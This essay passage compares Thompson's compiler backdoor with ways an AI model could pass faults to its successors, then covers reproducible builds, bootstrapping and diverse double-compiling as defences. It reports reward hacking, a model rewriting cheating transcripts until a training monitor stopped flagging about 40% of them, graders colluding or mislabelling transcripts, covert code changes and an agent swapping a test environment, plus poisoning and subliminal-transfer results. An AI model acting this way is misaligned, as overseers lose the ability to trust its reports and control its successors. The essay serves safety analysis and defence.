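*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) focuses more on how a compromise spreads. AI agents go through a cycle similar to an OODA loop, which consists of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An attacker can plant text in what an agent observes, and the agent may repeat it in its summary of the conversation, where it influences later steps. Raghavan and Schneier argue that training has the same weakness, since each phase builds on any compromise in the phases before it. They call this Thompson's attack "all over again" and conclude that developers have to design integrity into a system from the start.

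An operator can delete a contaminated summary, although the agent then loses the context. Deleting one lesson from a model's weights is much harder, so the comparison with Thompson fits training better than an agent's memory. Raghavan and Schneier also say that AI systems can't verify their own integrity, because they would be using the same corrupted mechanisms to do it. This is circular trust, but people and unrelated tools can still examine the system.

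### Data, grades, evaluations and code

A model can affect its successor most directly by writing text that the successor learns from. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned similarly from still earlier ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic says it does not generally train models now to make their reasoning look any particular way, but it names this inheritance as the main indirect incentive it knows of for reasoning to look a particular way.

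Thompson's compilers passed on the number for the vertical tab in much the same way. Nobody at Anthropic meant to pass the incentive on, and it may have little effect today. Any effect would matter for security, because monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Accidental errors can also pass from one model to the next this way. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the software that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If later models learn from these models' transcripts, the error could still affect them after Anthropic has fixed the software.

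A model can also influence the next model less directly, by grading its work. In reinforcement learning, a higher score makes a model more likely to repeat what it did, so the next model learns the faults that its grader misses. Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task, and the monitor detected about 90% of them. It did not reliably catch one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. A grader with that weakness would train the next model to sound confident when it is wrong.

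Evaluations influence whether the laboratory releases the new model, retrains it or gives it more access, although they don't change its weights. Claude models score many of these tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the company's August 2026 risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The model took 24 minutes and properly began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment, but disclosing this conflict of interest didn't remove it.

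Finally, a model can also pass on code. The network rule in the opening case would remain after the model that wrote it had retired, and so would any fault in the software that trains new models. Thompson's attack also used software, so this channel is the closest to it in that respect, but people can usually read the code that a model passes on.

A single agent can now do much of the work of shaping another model. In an early study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. The resulting model's alignment scores came close to those of the released model. According to the study, such agents still need to get better at detecting subtle failures.

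People could read a training set of 2,400 examples in 120 hours, at three minutes per example, but reading it might not reveal a fault.

### How Anthropic rates its safeguards

Anthropic (2025) included two of these channels in a pilot risk report. Both were still among the eight pathways in the August 2026 report, according to thezvi. In the first, a model inserts weaknesses into the company's code that later models would find easily but people would not. In the second, a model that writes or edits training data uses it to give its successor misaligned goals. The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview rates each reason for thinking serious harm is unlikely.

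| Reason | Code backdoors | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| The model probably has no inclination to do it | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring and review would catch it | Moderate | Weak |
| Other security tools would limit it | Moderate | Not listed |
| Later safeguards will be better | Not listed | Weak |

Training data gets the lower ratings partly because Anthropic's automatic filters cover much but not all of it. Staff also spot-check it. The company expects these measures to stop most egregiously harmful data and any large amount of suspicious data, but says they are not enough to rule the risk out. Checks are usually less strict for data used to train monitors, which is unfortunate because a fault in that data could hide faults elsewhere.

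Much of the argument for both pathways depends on the moderate rating in the top row. That rating is based on the alignment assessment, in which Claude models did much of the scoring, and on real use inside the company, where people could notice odd behaviour themselves. A laboratory wanting to rely less on circular trust would therefore gain most by strengthening the lower rows, which don't depend on what the model is inclined to do.

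Anthropic also argues that deliberate poisoning would be difficult. The model would have to supply enough data to change its successor, make each example look innocent, and keep the total amount of suspicious material small. A single lapse would not be enough, because one transcript could not hold the data needed. If a model did put weaknesses into code, Anthropic thinks this would most likely be a side effect of getting around an obstacle in another task.

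The data pathway excludes traits that transfer unintentionally. Anthropic says that training on a wide range of one model's outputs often transfers its tendencies to the next model, and expects future safety work to account for this. The exclusion makes sense in a list of things a model might do on purpose, but it leaves out the inherited incentive about written reasoning and would leave out most honest errors.

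thezvi presses a related objection. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents that were pursuing their own tasks corrupted part of the training pipeline incidentally, and this could do as much damage as deliberate sabotage of safety research. He also thinks that a company can't show it is safe by listing eight dangers and answering each, because the next failure may not be on the list. That is a fair criticism of the overall conclusion, though it doesn't weaken the ratings of the two pathways themselves.

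### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Spot-checks and filters rely on the content of the data, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a trait can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to that trait.

In one experiment, researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers train a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment.

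One proposed explanation is that words and numbers are entangled inside the model, so making one more likely also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. The teacher's preference for cats would slightly change which numbers it produces, and a student with the same internal connections would pick up the preference by learning to copy those numbers. A human reader would see nothing wrong with the lists because they contain nothing about cats.

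Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in Qwen, a small open model from Alibaba. Nief and colleagues produced it for more animals but found it fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, an untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the student with the highest rate mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when given no system prompt. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

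Other studies from 2026 make this channel look more robust and harder for a laboratory to dismiss. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by about 19 percentage points, and by 18 points even when the text contradicted that preference.

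More worryingly, misalignment can also spread this way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes students that learned from deliberately misaligned teachers after Gemini 2.5 Flash, another company's model, had removed the misaligned outputs. The students still showed misalignment, though less often than their teachers. This happened even when the student wrote the text and the teacher only gave feedback on it, which suggests that a model could pass on traits by grading text as well as by writing it. In that setting, filtering out 15–20% of the samples made no difference after three passes through the data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can also transfer.

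*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that transfer does not require the teacher and student models to share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Some of the students, however, learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry far more information than finished text. Researchers had previously found little transfer between models with different origins, which suggested that a laboratory could prevent it by using another company's model to write its training data. Doing so may still reduce the risk, but the new finding removes the reason to treat it as a guarantee.

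These results undermine the assumption that training data is safe if a person reads it and finds nothing wrong. They are far from showing a model that plants goals in its successor, since the teachers had no plan and most of the traits were harmless. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly for undesirable traits. This seems right, provided that a copy of the same model doesn't do the testing.

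### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much data from outsiders an attacker would need to poison a model. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

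The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in later training, where a backdoor made models obey harmful requests they otherwise refused.

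Random spot-checks would be nearly useless against so few documents. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training sets would have held about 155 million. A person who read 10,000 at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. An automatic filter would do much better here because gibberish is easy to recognise, but an attacker with a less conspicuous aim might not leave such an obvious sign.

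A model that writes training data could easily produce 250 documents, so quantity is unlikely to stop it. It would also have to make them look innocent. Anthropic tested something close to this by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating to make the training monitor less likely to flag them. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every tested kind of cheating as severe. When the model could revise repeatedly using the monitor's feedback, about 40% fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers repeated revision unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

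### Claude as a grader of Claude

When a laboratory uses one model to grade another, it has to consider collusion as well as error. Anthropic uses "collusion" to mean that graders systematically cooperate with the model under test to hide evidence of its misalignment. It thinks this is unlikely, mainly because its researchers spent tens of hours reviewing transcripts.

If they spent 50 hours on the review, at five minutes per transcript, and chose 40% of the transcripts without using a model's scores, they would have read 240 chosen that way. Even if the grader was right on all 240, its overall error rate could still be just over 1%. The hours and the 40% are invented, and Anthropic says only that it saw few important misses. The review is therefore good evidence against widespread collusion, but a grader that covered up one case in a thousand would probably pass it.

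The small tests mentioned earlier, of whether one copy of a model would cover for another, add little evidence. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic has also published simulations in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, or covertly changed code. The researchers were searching for such failures, so the simulations are weak evidence of how often they would occur in real use. They do show that current models can misuse a grader's position.

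A direct way to test the whole process is to build a misaligned model on purpose and see whether the checks find it. Anthropic's auditors found the misaligned models in earlier exercises of this kind, although an automated auditor working alone detected the planted quirk in only seven of ten cases. In the most recent exercise, the audit missed the test model, which put bugs into code only under a condition that did not arise in the audit. Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its training monitor flagged the data that produced the model.

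Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the audit's failure, and it is reassuring that other checks caught what the audit missed. However, nobody had trained this model to hide what it was doing outside the original setting. Unlike an audit, which takes place before release, monitoring of real use can detect a fault only after the model has started work. By then, the model may be writing data for its successor. Of the checks in this exercise, only the training monitor could have prevented that.

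### Where models differ from compilers

Thompson's victims had clean source code, even though it misled them. A model's weights have no readable source. The closest equivalent is the training data, but nobody can read a list of numbers and work out that training on it will make a model like cats. This makes the defender's job harder, because an engineer who suspects a compiler can check whether the executable matches its source, but there is no specification of what each weight in a model should be.

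Training is also noisy, so a tendency may grow weaker or stronger as one model passes it to the next. If each new model inherits a fraction r of its predecessor's tendency, rⁿ of the original remains after n generations. When r is 0.5, about 3% is left after five generations. Thompson's compiler copied its hidden code exactly, so r was 1 and the code never faded by itself.

The published evidence mostly suggests that r is below 1 for traits that nothing reinforces. Students were less misaligned than their teachers, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The backdoor did not vanish at once, but this result runs against Raghavan and Schneier's unqualified statement that later training preserves backdoors. Noise therefore helps the defender here. But if a trait earns higher scores, r can exceed 1. If r were 1.2, a tendency to state wrong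 answers confidently would be about two and a half times as strong after five generations, without anybody planning it. Noise also makes two untampered training runs produce different weights, so retraining is a poor substitute for recompiling and comparing files.

Thompson designed his code to survive, but no model is known to have arranged to persist in a successor. Anthropic saw essentially no signs that Mythos Preview wanted to make a later model misaligned and deceptive. This is the defender's biggest advantage at present, but it could change with future models. An outsider could also deliberately make misalignment pass from one model to the next. Anthropic admits that its monitoring relies partly on secrecy and would work less well against misalignment planted by a skilled person or an earlier Claude model that knew the details. It considers either case very unlikely.

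Defenders can also test a model's behaviour in far more situations than anyone tries with a compiler. This works well for faults that show up often, but it is likely to miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, just as tests of the login program missed Thompson's backdoor unless someone typed his password. Yona cites a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which proves that under standard cryptographic assumptions some backdoors will escape any practical amount of such testing.

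Researchers can also find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a particular idea, suppress them, and watch what changes. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to noticing a test, Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic didn't show that this method would reliably expose a hidden fault, so the method is still much weaker than reading a program.

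A laboratory has an advantage that Thompson's victims lacked. Thompson reportedly altered the disassembler to hide his code, but Yona thinks no AI system will be able to hide its weights from a defender in this way for the foreseeable future. The laboratory can copy the weights to a separate machine and examine them with its own tools. It would lose much of that advantage if it let the same model write the tools.

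## Rebuilding software from source and from a small start

The tools that examine a model's weights and the firewall that enforces a network rule are all programs. A laboratory can check them without relying on a model's assessment. It can build each program again somewhere else to confirm that the executable matches the reviewed source, and it can rebuild the compiler starting from a program short enough to read by hand.

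### Comparing fingerprints

Debian is a free operating system, and in 2015 members of its community launched a project called Reproducible Builds. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. The environment includes the versions of all the tools. It may also include the folder where the build runs, the user's name, the language settings and the time zone, according to Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?*

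The check works as follows.

1. The publisher releases the program, its source code and a record of the build environment.
2. Several parties with separate machines and administrators recreate the environment and build the program.
3. Each party calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
4. If all the fingerprints match the published program, users can accept it. If one differs, somebody compares the files to find out why.

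An attacker has to make the same change on every builder's machine to get a tampered program through. One outside rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds swap, but rebuilding xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Builders therefore need to start from the source that people reviewed, which can be hard to identify. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that the usual method, matching version labels, failed for 15% of the 2,984 popular Python packages that Li, Jiang and colleagues studied.

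Most differences between builds are harmless. A compiler may write the date or the name of the build folder into the executable, or a packaging tool may add files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers can prevent these differences by using a fixed date and sorting the files. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025), automatic tests for four common causes explained only 19.7% of 86,317 mismatched packages. Build dates accounted for most of the explained cases.

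That leaves many differences to investigate, and a laboratory may be tempted to give the job to a model. The model would then decide which differences are harmless, much as it decides which alerts to dismiss. Repairing the build until no differences remain is safer.

### How much software passes

The Debian figure in this table comes from *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), and the Nix figure comes from Malka and colleagues. Reproducible Builds summarised the Android and Python studies in July 2026 and the Docker study in February (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

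| Software | What the builders tried to match | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for standard PCs | Packages that Debian distributes | 97.2% |
| Nix, a large software collection | Packages from April 2023 | About 91% |
| F-Droid, a collection of Android apps | 18,904 app versions that had matched before | 94% of the 83% that still built |
| Popular Python packages | Published packages, using two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
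| Docker images, which bundle a program with its surroundings | Images from 2,000 GitHub projects | 2.7% of the 56% that built |

Debian has improved greatly since September 2013, when only 24% of its packages passed reproducibility tests, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). Debian's newer testing service recreates the original build conditions as closely as it can. Reproducible Builds runs a separate test that deliberately varies the conditions, and 95.4% of packages pass it.

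*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) noted that none of the largest Linux distributions required packages to be reproducible. In July 2025, SUSE made reproducible builds an official goal for its enterprise system (Reproducible Builds, 2025). Debian introduced a reproducibility requirement in May 2026. Its software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and does the same for existing packages that stop being reproducible (Gevers, *bits from the release team*, 2026). Maintainers can request exceptions, and older packages that have never passed can stay for now.

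Security updates are a weak spot. In May 2026, only 82.7% of security updates for Debian's current release had passed reproduction tests on standard PCs, although the failures came from just 15 source packages. A laboratory may therefore have to install an urgent update before anyone has reproduced it.

The low figures for Python and Docker matter to AI companies, which use both heavily. Most of these projects have probably never tried to make their builds reproducible, so the figures are not evidence of widespread tampering. A tool that ignores certain known differences raised the Python figures to 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source. The tool's rules for ignoring differences then become part of the trusted base, because an attacker could try to hide a change among the differences it ignores.

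A laboratory controls its own builds, so it could make them reproducible in stages, starting with the firewall, the sandbox software, the job scheduler and the programs that collect logs.

### When every builder has the same compiler

Matching fingerprints can't rule out a trusting-trust attack. Debian's service rebuilds each package with the tool versions used for the original. If the original compiler was compromised, it will add the same hidden code to every rebuild, and all the fingerprints will match.

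Suppose three builders each have an independent 5% chance of being under an attacker's control. The chance that the attacker controls all three is 0.0125%. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that their shared compiler is compromised, a tampered program has about a 0.11% chance of passing. A fourth builder would hardly reduce this. (The numbers are invented.)

One remedy is to repeat the build with an unrelated compiler, as in diverse double-compiling. Another is to trace where the first compiler came from. It was built with an older compiler, which was built with an even older one, and the chain usually ends in executables that people download and trust. For Guix, a Linux distribution from the GNU project, these starting files once totaled about 250 MB. The Guix project describes them as practically impossible to audit, so they could hide a backdoor like Thompson's.

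### Starting from 357 bytes

Software is bootstrappable if people can build it without relying on an executable that has no source code. In 2023, Guix announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that it could build its more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte program.

The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte that each pair stands for. For example, it turns the text `58` into the byte 58, a processor instruction. Its own source is a list of such pairs with comments explaining them, so a person can compare the source with the executable one byte at a time, without trusting a compiler. At one minute per byte, this would take about six hours, compared with about 475 years of nonstop work for the old 250 MB.

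The later steps build more capable tools.

1. Hex0 builds slightly more convenient versions of itself, which lead to an assembler and then to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of the C language.
2. M2-Planet builds Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C that, together with a compiler written in the language Scheme, can compile more ordinary C.
3. Mes builds TinyCC, a small C compiler.
4. TinyCC leads to an old version of GCC, the standard GNU compiler, and old versions of GCC build newer ones.

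Like Thompson's compiler, hex0 can build itself, but a person can check it without running it. An attacker could compromise the final GCC through this chain only by hiding code in the source of one of the steps, where a reader could find it. The sources are still long, and GCC alone has millions of lines. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* describes an effort to help people trace and review the steps of a related project.

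People must trust more than the 357 bytes of hex0. According to Guix's announcement, the builds still relied on a 25 MiB program to run the first steps, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0. They also needed a running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A compromised kernel could change a file as the compiler reads it.

In January 2026, developers added a similar bootstrap to the Nix collection. Besides the starting program, it still depends on the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, and software that does the job of Nix itself (Atemu and Ramses, 2026, *Nixpkgs Stdenv*). Live-bootstrap could supply the kernel and Nix, because it can start on a machine with no operating system. But according to its documentation, nobody can yet run the process without first preparing it on another system.

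*A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, a student's thesis project, combines live-bootstrap with Nix to build a whole operating system. When someone else tried it, the build stopped because a newly built package had the wrong fingerprint. The student explained that moving one of the downloads to another website had changed the fingerprint. The check had detected the change, but the user needed the student's explanation to know that it was harmless.

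### What a matching build proves about AI-written code

Suppose a laboratory uses these methods on the firewall that enforces the network rule in the opening case. It builds the firewall from the reviewed source with a bootstrapped compiler, and the result matches the executable in use. The laboratory can then conclude that nobody swapped the source during the build, as at SolarWinds, or hid code in the compiler's executable. A simple program can compare the fingerprints of the two firewall executables, so the comparison doesn't depend on the model's character.

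The same kind of comparison would help with files that need no compiling. When the agent at OpenAI replaced a trusted test environment, it gave its copy the same name, but the copy would have had a different fingerprint. For a plain-text setting, a program can compare the version on the live machine with the version people merged, which would reveal a change an agent had made directly to the machine.

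The rule itself would pass, because the live version matches what one copy of the model wrote and another approved. Levsen points out that insecure software stays insecure when it is built reproducibly. A reproducible build shows which source is running, but that source may be harmful and its reviewer may have missed it. If a model both wrote and reviewed the source, the model is still checking its own work.

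The Guix bootstrap chain goes through GCC 2.95.3, which dates from 2001, so no AI model can have put a fault in that version. But a model may have written some of the recent patches and scripts that make old tools work today.

A laboratory can also undermine the check by giving one agent administrator access to all the machines that rebuild the firewall, because those machines then count as one builder. Companies also can't rebuild software without its source. NVIDIA's cuBLAS, a widely used library for the arithmetic in AI models, is closed-source, so a laboratory that uses it has to trust NVIDIA's executable.

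### Why weights are harder to rebuild

A model's weights are also the output of a program, so a laboratory could in principle repeat the training and compare the resulting files. By default, the files won't match, because training begins with random weights and usually takes the data in random order. Engineers can reproduce both by reusing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random-looking values.

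Arithmetic is a less obvious cause. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The chips that train models perform many additions at once and may combine the results in a different order each time. Later steps build on the tiny differences this produces.

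Engineers can keep the order fixed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that keeps the order fixed when training a much larger model, and its developers say this slows training very little. Developers can therefore avoid some of the noise in training, but repeating a run exactly still generally requires the same type of chip and the same software versions.

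Cost is the bigger obstacle, because repeating a training run in full takes as much computing as the original. Hatta considers it unrealistic to require this for trillion-parameter models at 2026 prices and suggests starting with small models. Outsiders would also need the exact training data, which companies seldom release.

A perfect match would show that the declared code and data produced these weights, so nobody had altered the weights afterwards or secretly used other data. But if an earlier model had put poisoned examples in the declared data, the second run would learn from them too, so the comparison would not detect faults inherited through the data.

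### Replaying a model's answers

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model produces some of its own training data during the run. To repeat the run exactly, the laboratory must also reproduce the model's answers.

A model can answer the same question differently even when it is set to always choose the most likely next word. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of this variation to batching, in which a server handles several requests together. The size of the group affects how the chip splits up its sums, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is.

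Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds the numbers in the same order regardless of the group's size. The lab got identical answers in 1,000 runs of an open model, with an overhead of about 61.5%, according to Hatta. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, reduced the overhead to about 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

Other designs try to avoid slowing every request. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that, in one test, a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the speed of its whole group by 56%. Its design instead generates text quickly, checks it in a repeatable way, and goes back if the results differ. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the group size, which wastes computing power when there are few requests. *Vosti* (2026) uses formal verification to establish, under stated assumptions, that an answer will not depend on the other requests.

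If a model's answers are repeatable, a laboratory could use them to check its records. It could keep the exact weights, input and settings that a model used to approve a network rule, then run the review again on a separate machine. A different answer would suggest that someone had edited the record or used another model. The same answer would confirm that the model named in the record approved the rule, but would not make the approval any more likely to be right.

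### Repeating part of a training run

A verifier can repeat small parts of a training run instead of the whole run. In *OVIG* (2026), the company doing the training saves the model's state at regular intervals and commits to the whole series, so it can't change a saved state later. A verifier then loads one saved state, carries out the declared training steps, and compares the result with the next saved state.

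A run of 100,000 steps with a state saved every 100 steps has 1,000 intervals, and repeating 20 of them takes about 2% of the original computing. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the verifier picks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Twenty checks therefore have about an 88% chance of finding one if 100 intervals are false, but only a 2% chance if a single interval is false.

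The verifier must choose which intervals to check after the company has committed to its records, or the company could falsify only the intervals that won't be checked. The verifier doesn't have to choose purely at random. Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method described in *ReplayAudit* (2026), concentrates on the intervals in which the weights changed most. This should help against tampering that causes a large change, but an attacker who knows the rule could spread the tampering over many small changes.

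If the verifier's chips differ from the company's, the results will not match exactly, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Accepting larger differences makes false alarms less likely but also makes an attacker's changes easier to miss.

Random checks are also poor at catching a record assembled from parts of different runs, because there may be only one false join. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) instead recommends running tests that need little compute on every segment. *SciCheck* (2026) includes one such test for copies of earlier saved states, which someone who skipped part of the training might use to fill the gap. Honest training does not repeat states, so the test compares each state with the one from exactly one pass through the data earlier.

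Another method tests which data the model has seen. A model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests testing the model's saved states for this effect on recent data. The test is better at showing that the company used the declared data than at showing that it used nothing else. It could easily miss a few hundred extra documents, which are enough to create some backdoors.

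These methods are mostly designed for a verifier who distrusts the company doing the training. A laboratory could also use them internally to check whether an agent with access to the cluster had changed a training run. To avoid circular trust, the laboratory would have to keep the saved states, the choice of intervals and the comparison out of that agent's control.

### Signed records as a weaker substitute

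Where nobody has the resources to repeat the work, a laboratory can at least record how it was done. A signed provenance record lists the source, the instructions and the machine that produced a file. It also includes the file's fingerprint and a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can create. Reproducible Builds (2024) reported in November that PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, had begun to support signed statements about packages.

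The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. A build system like the one at SolarWinds could have signed a normal-looking record for a tampered program, because the system did not detect the swap. Signed results from several independent builders are stronger evidence. Malka and colleagues recommend that installation tools compare such results automatically, but found that the infrastructure for this mostly did not exist in early 2025.

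A laboratory could sign a fingerprint of a model's weights at the end of training and check it each time a machine loads the model. This would detect later changes, as long as no model could use the signing key, but it would not show what happened during training.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) combines signed records with repeated steps to cover training as well. Each record contains fingerprints of the model's state before and after an update, so the records form a chain. The verifier recalculates selected parts and rejects the chain if the program that signed it is not a known build. People must therefore trust whatever vouches for that program, and a reproducible build would let them check which source code the program came from.

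Hatta proposes a signed log, whose entries cannot be changed later, for AI systems that help improve themselves. It would contain every saved state of the system, every change the system made to its training code, and every dataset it created. The log would not stop a model from passing on a fault, but it would show which later models had learned from that model's data or grades. If a laboratory found a blind spot in Claude Opus 4.5, for example, it could test those later models first.

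## Checking with an independent second tool or model

Starting from 357 bytes gives people a new compiler whose history they can trace. A laboratory that would rather keep its existing compiler can check it with a second compiler that somebody else wrote, and this test can be close to conclusive. A laboratory can also ask another company's model to review its own model's work, but agreement between two models proves much less.

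### Compiling a compiler twice

Henry Spencer described diverse double-compiling in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it, worked out its assumptions and gave the first public demonstration. Suppose a laboratory doubts the compiler that produced its firewall, and has both the compiler's executable and the source code that supposedly matches it.

1. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces an intermediate compiler.
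2. The engineer compiles the same source again, this time with the intermediate compiler. This produces a rebuilt compiler.
3. A simple program compares the rebuilt compiler with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

The intermediate compiler will almost certainly contain different instructions from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate a large program in the same way. But it should behave the same, since both supposedly came from the same source. Wheeler's example is a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. In step 2, the output is a compiler, so the suspect should match it exactly if it hasn't been tampered with.

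The suspect executable never runs during steps 1 and 2, so its hidden code cannot copy itself into the result. Applied to Thompson's compiler, the test would have produced the clean executable, which would not have matched the larger one he had installed.

A match means that the executable does what its source code specifies, with nothing hidden from a person who reads the source. Wheeler's formal proof of this assumes that the second compiler, the comparison program and the machines they run on contain nothing that would affect the result. It also assumes that the second compiler interprets the source as its programmers intended, including any non-standard features of the language. For an honest compiler to match, it must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. A mismatch shows that an assumption has failed or that the executable did not come from the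 source, but it doesn't show which.

The source can still be malicious, so somebody has to read it. An attacker could also add hidden code to the source of one version, use that version to compromise the next executable, and then delete the code from the source. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the test on every release before using that release to compile other software.

### Why the second compiler can be flawed

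The second compiler can be slow, expensive or missing most features, because it only has to compile one program correctly. It can even be malicious, since a backdoor that it inserts into banking software, for example, would not affect this test. The test would miss a compromised compiler only if the second compiler recognised the compromised compiler's source and inserted exactly the same hidden code.

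Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that the suspect compiler is compromised and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the second compiler would insert the same code. If an uncompromised compiler would always match, a match lowers the chance of compromise from 1% to about 0.001%. Wheeler describes passing the test as "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one" in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), a paper he first presented in 2005.

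Defenders can strengthen the evidence by choosing a second compiler that comes from a different organisation or predates the suspect compiler. They can also run the test on a different type of processor, or rename and reorder parts of the source before step 1 so that a trigger no longer matches it.

Using the second compiler as a check on the first forces an attacker to compromise both. If a laboratory switched to the second compiler instead, the attacker would need to compromise only that one.

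### Three demonstrations

Wheeler first tested TinyCC, the small C compiler that also appears in the Guix chain, using GCC as the second compiler. The files didn't match, for two reasons. A bug made TinyCC choose longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. TinyCC also stored a 10-byte number in 12 bytes, and the last two held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, the files were identical.

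Wheeler then tried two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one deliberately corrupted. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly and could reproduce themselves, so the usual bootstrap test would have passed either. Wheeler's test matched the clean compiler and rejected the corrupted one. The differences between the files quickly revealed that the corrupted compiler checked for a login program.

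The largest test was on GCC, with Intel's compiler as the second compiler. Wheeler chose GCC 3.0.4, an old version, partly because Intel's compiler couldn't easily handle several newer ones. The files matched only after he fixed GCC's build instructions, which had been copying part of an earlier compiler's output into the final result without rebuilding it.

Wheeler had made this copy of GCC himself. An attempt to check the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, failed because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it compiled GCC. The demonstration shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it did not verify one that the public was using. Reproducible builds help because they include a record of how the software was compiled.

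### Why two models cannot match in this way

The compiler test works because the source code determines one correct output. A code review has no single correct wording, and even its verdict can be a matter of judgement. Two uncompromised models could object to different things in the network rule from the opening case, or one could approve the rule and the other object. Making each model's answers repeatable would not help, because the two models could still disagree. A laboratory also can't rebuild its model using a rival's, because the rival's training data and grades would produce different weights even without tampering.

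Disagreement between two models is weak evidence of tampering because honest models also disagree. Suppose two honest models disagree about 1,000 of every 10,000 changes. An attacker then alters one of them to approve a kind of dangerous rule that appears once in every 10,000 changes, and the other model objects to it. The two now disagree about 1,001 changes. Nobody would notice the increase, and any one disagreement has only about a 0.1% chance of being due to the attacker.

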